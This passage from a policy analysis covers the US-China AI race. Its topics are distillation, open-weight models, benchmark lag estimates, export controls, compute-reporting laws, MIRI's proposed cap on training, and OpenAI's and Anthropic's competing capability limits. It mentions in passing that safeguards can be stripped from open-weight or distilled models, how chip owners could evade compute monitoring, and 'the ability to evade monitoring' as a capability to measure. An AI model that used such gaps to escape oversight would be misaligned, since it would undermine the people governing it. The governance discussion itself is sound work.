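Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press (2026) that finding distillation among legitimate requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Lambert expects distillation to be far harder to restrict than chip shipments. A distiller can spread its questions across thousands of accounts and several American companies, whereas a chip is a single physical object.

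### What open weights change

A developer that downloads an open-weight model skips pre-training altogether. Suppose it wants to adapt DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, using 20 billion tokens, the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. By the formula used for V3, this takes

6 × 13 billion × 20 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about 1/1,600 of the compute that DeepSeek used to pre-train it. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100 H100s would finish in 15 hours, at a cost of about $3,000 if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Extensive reinforcement learning would cost much more, but most users don't need it.

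Running one copy is also cheap. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill the memory of 20 H100s, which would rent for $40 an hour. BIS's November rule on rentals applies only from about 758 H100s, enough for 37 copies. A thousand copies would need 20,000 H100s, as many as in the GPT-4 example. As with a stolen model, limits on compute therefore restrict large-scale use much more than they restrict possession.

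Releasing a model's weights can also help a developer get around a shortage of chips. American and European cloud companies can lawfully host a Chinese open-weight model on their own hardware, so the model can reach a large market even if its developer can serve only a small one. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. The developer gains influence but less revenue when others host its model, and the hosts' chips do not run its experiments.

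An approval scheme that covers only training or first release does not restrict people who later download an open-weight model. They can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from Claude, so an open-weight release of such a model could spread dangerous capabilities with little protection.

Most of these new actors, however, do not compete for the lead. They rely on the latest released models and depend on a few developers to keep releasing more. Those developers sometimes change their release policies. Meta has backed away from open release and Alibaba has shown signs of doing so, while Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek released R1.

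### Following and overtaking

Copying brings a follower closer to the leader, but a follower can only copy models that already exist, so to get ahead it needs its own advances in data or algorithms, or more compute. According to Epoch AI, even a developer that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

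With good data and fast iteration, a student model can still surpass its teacher, particularly if the teacher is several months old. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it. Distillation alone won't put a follower ahead in a race, but it can bring the follower close enough to take the lead with a modest advance of its own.

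Approval before release can slow a follower that relies on copying. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and a follower needs four months to collect outputs and train on them. If the leader releases the model immediately, the follower has its copy in May. If approval takes two months, the leader releases in March and the follower has its copy in July. By then the leader has had the model for six months instead of four, so the wait has not reduced its technical lead over this follower. The wait does not slow a rival that trains independently, which continues to gain on the leader as before.

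Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. It has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that holding back such models would set back mainly independent developers, and only temporarily, because large Chinese technology companies have plenty of their own data. Trailing developers can also distil open models, which Lambert thinks may be easier than distilling closed ones. If approval delays only one American developer, a distiller can switch to another company's model, as Zhipu did.

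## How far behind the restricted developers are

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap is wider in hacking, hard mathematics and long unsupervised tasks than in web design, and a wave of American releases in November has widened it. Nobody has measured how much of the lag the chip controls caused.

### How scores become months

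To calculate a lag, an evaluator scores many models on the same tests and finds when the leading country first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3. The best American score was 144.6 on 31 March 2025, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 147.1 on 16 April, from OpenAI's o3. Qwen3 was therefore between 3.3 and 3.8 months behind.

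The real uncertainty is much larger. Qwen3's confidence interval extends about three points either way, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the frontier rises three points in about two and a half months, so Qwen3's lag could have been from one to six months.

Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines in months. This smooths out the jumps from each release, but it can hide a real change of pace. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) applied both methods to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Comparing K3 with the nearest American models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend lines gave 6.1 months.

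Both figures measure past lags. Forecasts of how long China will take to match the current American leader can give a longer lag. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and on scaling01's trend line Chinese models reach its level in March 2027, 11 months later.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table gives the percentage score on each.

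| Benchmark | Unpublished tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | No | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 100 | 92 | 97 |
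| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who take exams. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five areas equal weight. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

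DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI's estimate is longer partly because of the two unpublished benchmarks, which would carry 30 per cent of the weight if the score depended only on these nine tests. Outsiders can't check PortBench, since CAISI built it and has not released its tasks. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek study in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

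Keeping some tests secret is reasonable because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. The largest gap in the table is on the hacking benchmark, whose tasks are public, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of them. The unpublished tests probably lengthen the measured lag, but V4 Pro would still lag without them.

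CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. Zhipu's June model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The shorter lag does not necessarily mean China gained two months between April and June, because CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 this time, and V4 Pro had done badly on it.

### Why the estimates differ

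Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It has separately found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put this second gap at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

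| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, V4 Pro | Chinese and American models | 8 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American models | 6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | Chinese and American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Open and closed models | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 |
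| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | Chinese and American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Even Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on the method. The average gap over that period was 8 points, which equals almost seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. One likely reason for the difference is that a strong new American model immediately widens the gap in points, while the lag in months is counted only from when the frontier passed the follower's level.

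Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent on a leaderboard. Bloomberg Intelligence found 6 per cent in June 2026, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year, ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. Less than three weeks later, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index. The best American model scored 58 on it and the best Chinese model trailed by 12 points, or 21 per cent, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap was so much larger because the new index used harder tests and a different scale, not because China had fallen behind that fast.

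Some of the variation comes from who runs the tests. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that developers report scores 5 percentage points higher on average than independent evaluators. The difference was about the same for American and Chinese developers, so exaggeration by Chinese companies alone does not explain the estimates of a short lag. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

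Most estimates also leave out finished but unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the general public did not get a model of about the same level, Fable 5, until 9 June. That level appears on a leaderboard of public models three and a half months late, which makes Chinese developers look that much closer. Chinese developers may also have stronger unreleased models, so adding the full three and a half months to the estimated gap could overstate it.

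Models differ more on long tasks than in chat. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on a test of autonomous research and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13. On realistic software engineering, V4.1 Flash had the best result of any open model, at 28 per cent, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46. These tests are more informative than users' votes on short answers for comparing developers that want AI to speed up their own research.

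### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 prompted the strongest claims that China had caught up. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks".

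Some independent results supported the excitement. K3 took first place on a leaderboard where people vote on web-page designs, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. By the usual rating formula, that gap means people would prefer K3's design to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1,543 on a private test of office work, behind Fable 5 at 1,574 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. Because the test is private, leaked questions can't explain K3's score.

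K3 did much worse in mathematics and hacking. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 per cent of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics questions, while some American models came close to 90 per cent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

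The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. American developers block many hacking requests, so a competitor that trains on their models' outputs can collect fewer good examples of hacking than of web design.

The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index falls exactly on the Chinese trend line. K3 was therefore about as good as one would expect from earlier Chinese progress, and the claim that it was a few weeks behind relied on the tests that suited the model best.

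Moonshot then struggled to serve the model. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because 48 hours of demand had brought it close to its capacity limit. The company wrote, "Our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. At one byte per parameter, one copy of K3 fills the memory of 35 H100s.

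Export controls may not be the only cause of the shortage. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said that Moonshot lacked the chips to meet the surge in demand, but that its main mistake was probably underestimating it, according to AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). However, Moonshot had been short of capacity before. After it released Kimi K2.5 early in the year, some business customers offered commitments worth tens of millions of dollars to secure priority access, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). A company with such customers would normally buy or rent more chips quickly, so the repeated shortages suggest that chip supply was a constraint.

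### The gap at the end of 2026

Huxiu reports that by 8 December the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis' new index had grown from 12 points to 18 in just over a month. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 65, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. The top American score had risen by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1. Huxiu also gives a gap of 4 points for January, but Artificial Analysis was using an older index then, so only the growth since October is a fair comparison.

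Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage too. An average task cost $5.08 with Zhipu's GLM-5.4, which scored 42, but only $1.01 with GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. A model that is cheap per token can still be expensive per task if it needs many more tokens.

The November rule on rented chips cannot have caused this widening. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before the rule took effect, and MiniMax released M4 two weeks after it, far too soon for losing a data centre to affect a finished model. Any effect would come later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as the effects of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation take hold. Moonshot's warning about slower releases also suggests the lag could grow.

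A nine-month lag would be only slightly above the long-run average Epoch AI found, and well below the maximum of 14 months. The forecast is therefore plausible, but a lag of that length would not by itself show that the new restrictions were unusually effective.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

There is no good comparison from before the controls, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, a few months after the first limits. Since then the rules have generally become stricter, but K3's lag in July 2026 was shorter than the average for the whole period. The controls may have had little effect, or stockpiles, smuggling, rentals and distillation may have hidden an effect that would otherwise have been large.

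A lack of money could also explain the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported in April that Moonshot's two latest funding rounds had raised just over $1.2 billion. That is about what Tencent agreed to pay for its rented cluster in Japan, so Moonshot could not have matched the American leaders' spending even if it could have bought any chip it wanted. This explanation is weaker for Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large profits from other businesses. Chip shortages also reduce revenue, as when Moonshot had to turn subscribers away.

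The French company Mistral is a rough point of comparison because it can buy whatever Nvidia chips it can afford. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, a level the best American models had passed 8 to 10 months earlier. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, released three weeks after Medium 3, scored 141.8. A developer can therefore fall well behind without export controls, and a restricted developer can do better than an unrestricted one. But comparing two companies can't show how well DeepSeek would have done with Mistral's access to chips.

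Talent may also explain part of the lag, and scaling01 lists it among the American advantages, along with data. But AI models are doing more of the skilled work, and they need chips to run. Huxiu reports that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's model-development tasks in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. A developer short of chips can use AI for less of this work, so limits on compute may soon slow its research as well as its training runs.

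The gap in computing power is far larger than the lag would suggest. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control over 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek and 5 times as much as ByteDance's main AI team by the end of 2026. If algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year, one of the estimates given earlier, a 36-fold shortfall would take three and a half years to make up, whereas DeepSeek's measured lag was eight months.

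Part of the explanation is that the leaders use much of their computing power to serve customers. V4 Pro also shows that a follower can train with less compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times the pre-training total for V4 Pro, which performed about as well. Eight months of better algorithms, at the same yearly rate, would halve the compute needed. The remaining factor of more than three could come from distillation, DeepSeek's engineering or errors in the estimates. Distillation alone could plausibly be enough, since it can cut the necessary compute several-fold. If so, the controls may have had a large effect that distillation mostly offset.

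To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, how many of those they would have used for training, and how much better their models would have been. The companies know the most about their cancelled orders and postponed experiments, but they have commercial and political reasons to exaggerate or hide the damage.

The November rule allows a more promising test. Researchers could compare developers that relied heavily on rented foreign chips with those that mostly used chips in China, before and after the licence deadline in February 2027. If the first group's models fell further behind while the second group's did not, the rule would be the likely cause. The two groups would also need similar exposure to the crackdown on distillation, which is happening at the same time. The results would be harder to interpret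 if Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong.

The controls probably explain some of the lag, but there is currently no sound basis for estimating how many months. There is better evidence that the controls limit how many people Chinese developers can serve.

### How many Chinese developers are close to the frontier

The number of near-frontier Chinese developers depends on what "near-frontier" means. Four (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot) have released models that were at most about eight months behind the American frontier. MiniMax could reasonably be counted as a fifth, because its M4 scored the same as Moonshot's latest model. Huxiu's ranking also includes StepFun, Tencent, Ant Group and Xiaomi, for a total of nine, although the last three were outside the global top 20. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists 15 Chinese companies with their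 own models, including ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei.

The number of leading Chinese developers has grown under the controls. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, after the controls began. CAISI noted in December 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. Xiaomi released its first models that year, and Meituan followed with LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. By contrast, Gul counts only three American companies competing for the frontier itself, though American developers face no export controls on the chips they use at home.

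Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, though at least five Chinese developers have come close. The controls seem to have delayed Chinese developers, but they clearly did not reduce the field to one or two that Washington could watch or negotiate with. Without the controls, even more Chinese companies might have come close, or a few large ones might have bought most of the chips and left the others behind.

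## Compute rules for developers that export controls do not reach

American developers can buy any AI chip they can afford, and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in its own TPU chips. ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese developers combined is 2.8 million. If Google declined to join an approval scheme, it would be an unconstrained competitor with far more compute than any Chinese company, and export controls would not slow its training in the United States.

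An American developer can currently decline such rules without penalty. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

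To restrain a company that stays outside such an agreement, a government would need binding rules. It could require reports on large training runs, put conditions on cloud companies, build checks into the chips, or cap the size of training runs.

### Reporting duties in force

A reporting duty lets a developer train a model but requires it to tell a regulator once its training compute passes a set number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets that number at 10²⁵ and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act covers American companies that offer their models in Europe, but it has much less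 power over a model that its developer keeps off the European market.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. They must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

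The US federal government had its own 10²⁶ threshold for less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply, to make developers report training runs above the threshold and the results of their safety tests. BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS issued a final rule.

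Regulators depend heavily on the developer's own count of the compute it used. An auditor with access to the billing records could multiply the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed, but would also need the utilisation rate. The training teams discussed earlier achieved 12 to 35 per cent, so an estimate from chip-hours alone could be wrong by a factor of three. California's penalties are also small compared with the cost of training. They are capped at $1 million per violation, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours at the speeds assumed earlier, which would cost almost $190 million at $2 an hour.

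None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. A government can use them to learn how close an unconstrained competitor is, but they do not slow that competitor down.

### Checks by cloud companies and by chips

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. It could report large training runs to a regulator, or refuse to host them without approval. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Conditions on those five suppliers would cover most of the computing power of two leading developers. BIS cannot impose such conditions through export controls, because renting out a chip in Texas to a company in California is not an export, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

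This tool fails against companies that own their data centres, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, because they would be reporting on themselves. As with the know-your-customer checks on foreign renters, a customer can also split its work among several providers, and then only a regulator that collects every provider's records can see the total. Google would also have a conflict of interest, because it both sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it.

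A check inside the chip would not depend on the cloud company. In the simplest version, the chip counts its own operations, signs the total with a secret key and sends it to a regulator. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that custodians of AI chips first report their computation to a national agency and a new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Later, the chips would report directly to the international agency. That agency would agree on computation limits with its member states, and the states would make the limits law. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

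An operation count does not show what the operations were for. Training involves much heavier traffic between chips than serving users does, so a monitor could often tell the two apart. Inspectors could get stronger evidence by obtaining copies of a model saved at different points in its training, repeating a short stretch of the training on chips they trust, and comparing the results. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model generates attempts at tasks, which looks much like serving users.

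Methods for checking chips remotely are also at an early stage, and owners could probably evade them if inspectors did not know where the chips were, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An owner could refuse to install the software update that switched the check on. Millions of chips already in data centres lack the features for such checks, so a developer could train on those instead for several years.

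### MIRI's draft agreement to cap training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They propose a compute cap for every developer in the world. They estimate that a pause by the US alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another developer caught up.

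The draft agreement has two thresholds:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach this in about two days at the speeds assumed earlier.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. The same cluster would pass the lower figure in 28 minutes.

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would stop anyone from training even those models again. People could keep using existing models.

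The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body would run the inspections. Member states would first have to locate their existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to those chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant checks that could replace some of the visits.

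At 30 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s take 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost seven years to reach 10²⁴. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume for their cost estimates, reaching 10²⁴ takes about two years. A small cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but would take years to break the ban.

The agreement would also prohibit research that advances general AI, because more efficient training would otherwise undermine its compute limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Without the research ban, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink just as fast, to less than one H100 after three years, and inspectors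 would eventually have to monitor home computers. Under the ban, officials would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the prohibited research, and inspectors would allow only listed methods in monitored training runs.

Members of this scheme would also use export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed outside it, and could follow up with sanctions or action to disrupt a project.

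An agreement of this kind would address the problem of unconstrained competitors more thoroughly than any other tool, because American and Chinese developers would face the same limits. Its drawbacks are also by far the largest. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the halt might have to last decades, and they acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for it. A country that left the agreement would still have its chips and could quickly resume large training runs.

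AI progress since November 2025 has weakened the draft. Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training are not enough once models can substantially automate AI research, because those models could find more efficient algorithms just by running. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model-development tasks, so an agreement signed now would probably need to limit how developers run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive.

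### How well compute thresholds track capability

Fixed thresholds can miss capable models even when everybody reports honestly. This table compares estimates of training compute with three of the thresholds. DeepSeek's figures cover only pre-training. The GPT-4.5 figure is ten times the GPT-4 estimate because Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports a tenfold increase.

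| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban) | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 in the US government's tests, but its pre-training compute falls just short of the European threshold, while GPT-5 is well over it. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning probably pushes V4-Pro over the threshold, since European guidance also counts compute used after pre-training. A similar model a year later might need only a third as much compute. To keep up with savings at that rate, the Commission would have had to lower its threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by August 2026, and the rule would then have covered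 a model as old as V3.

Compute thresholds can also miss models that improve mainly after pre-training. GPT-4.5 is the only model in the table above California's threshold, but OpenAI's o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index with a much older base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the first GPT-5 models on GPT-4o, so for 18 months nearly all its gains came from compute spent after pre-training. A cap that counted only pre-training would have missed those gains. California's SB 53 counts all stages, but GPT-5 still falls below its threshold on Epoch AI's speculative estimate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that such methods will make regulation more diffuse and complex, and recommends more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators could use.

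A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is the same size in law whether it takes place in one building or fifty, but inspectors may not find all the buildings. Suppose somebody hid a hundred clusters of 16 H100s each from the inspectors in MIRI's scheme and connected them over the internet. If the slow connections did not reduce efficiency, the 1,600 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 days. If they cut efficiency by a factor of ten, the run would take eight months. The chips would cost about $50 million at MIRI's price, and 1,600 is about 0.25% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips in China. Inspectors would have to find nearly every chip for the ban to be secure.

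Compute thresholds are more reliable for large American developers, since nobody could hide a million H100-equivalents. They would stay useful longer if they applied to the total compute a company controls instead of the compute used for each model. Such a rule would cover Google however efficient training became, and would cover DeepSeek only once it had acquired enough chips. It would be less precise, because a company can own many chips and use few of them for frontier training.

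### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI has suggested measuring the model itself. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a newly pre-trained model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

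loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and better models score lower on both.

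OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the wider policy eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a developer that could not prove its safeguards would have to stop, but the proposal so far lacks the details needed to make it binding. Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body able to slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

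A perplexity limit avoids two weaknesses of compute thresholds. It applies to the result of pre-training, so it does not loosen when training needs less compute, and a developer gains nothing by splitting a run between sites. It could also restrain developers more now than it would have a year ago. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the losses OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss in less than four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

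Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

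| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

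Kaplan also argues that developers could shift the number through their choice of training data or test format, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's point that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers but harder to turn into a limit that every company would interpret the same way. Each company currently calculates its loss on its own code, so even with loss, only trends can be compared.

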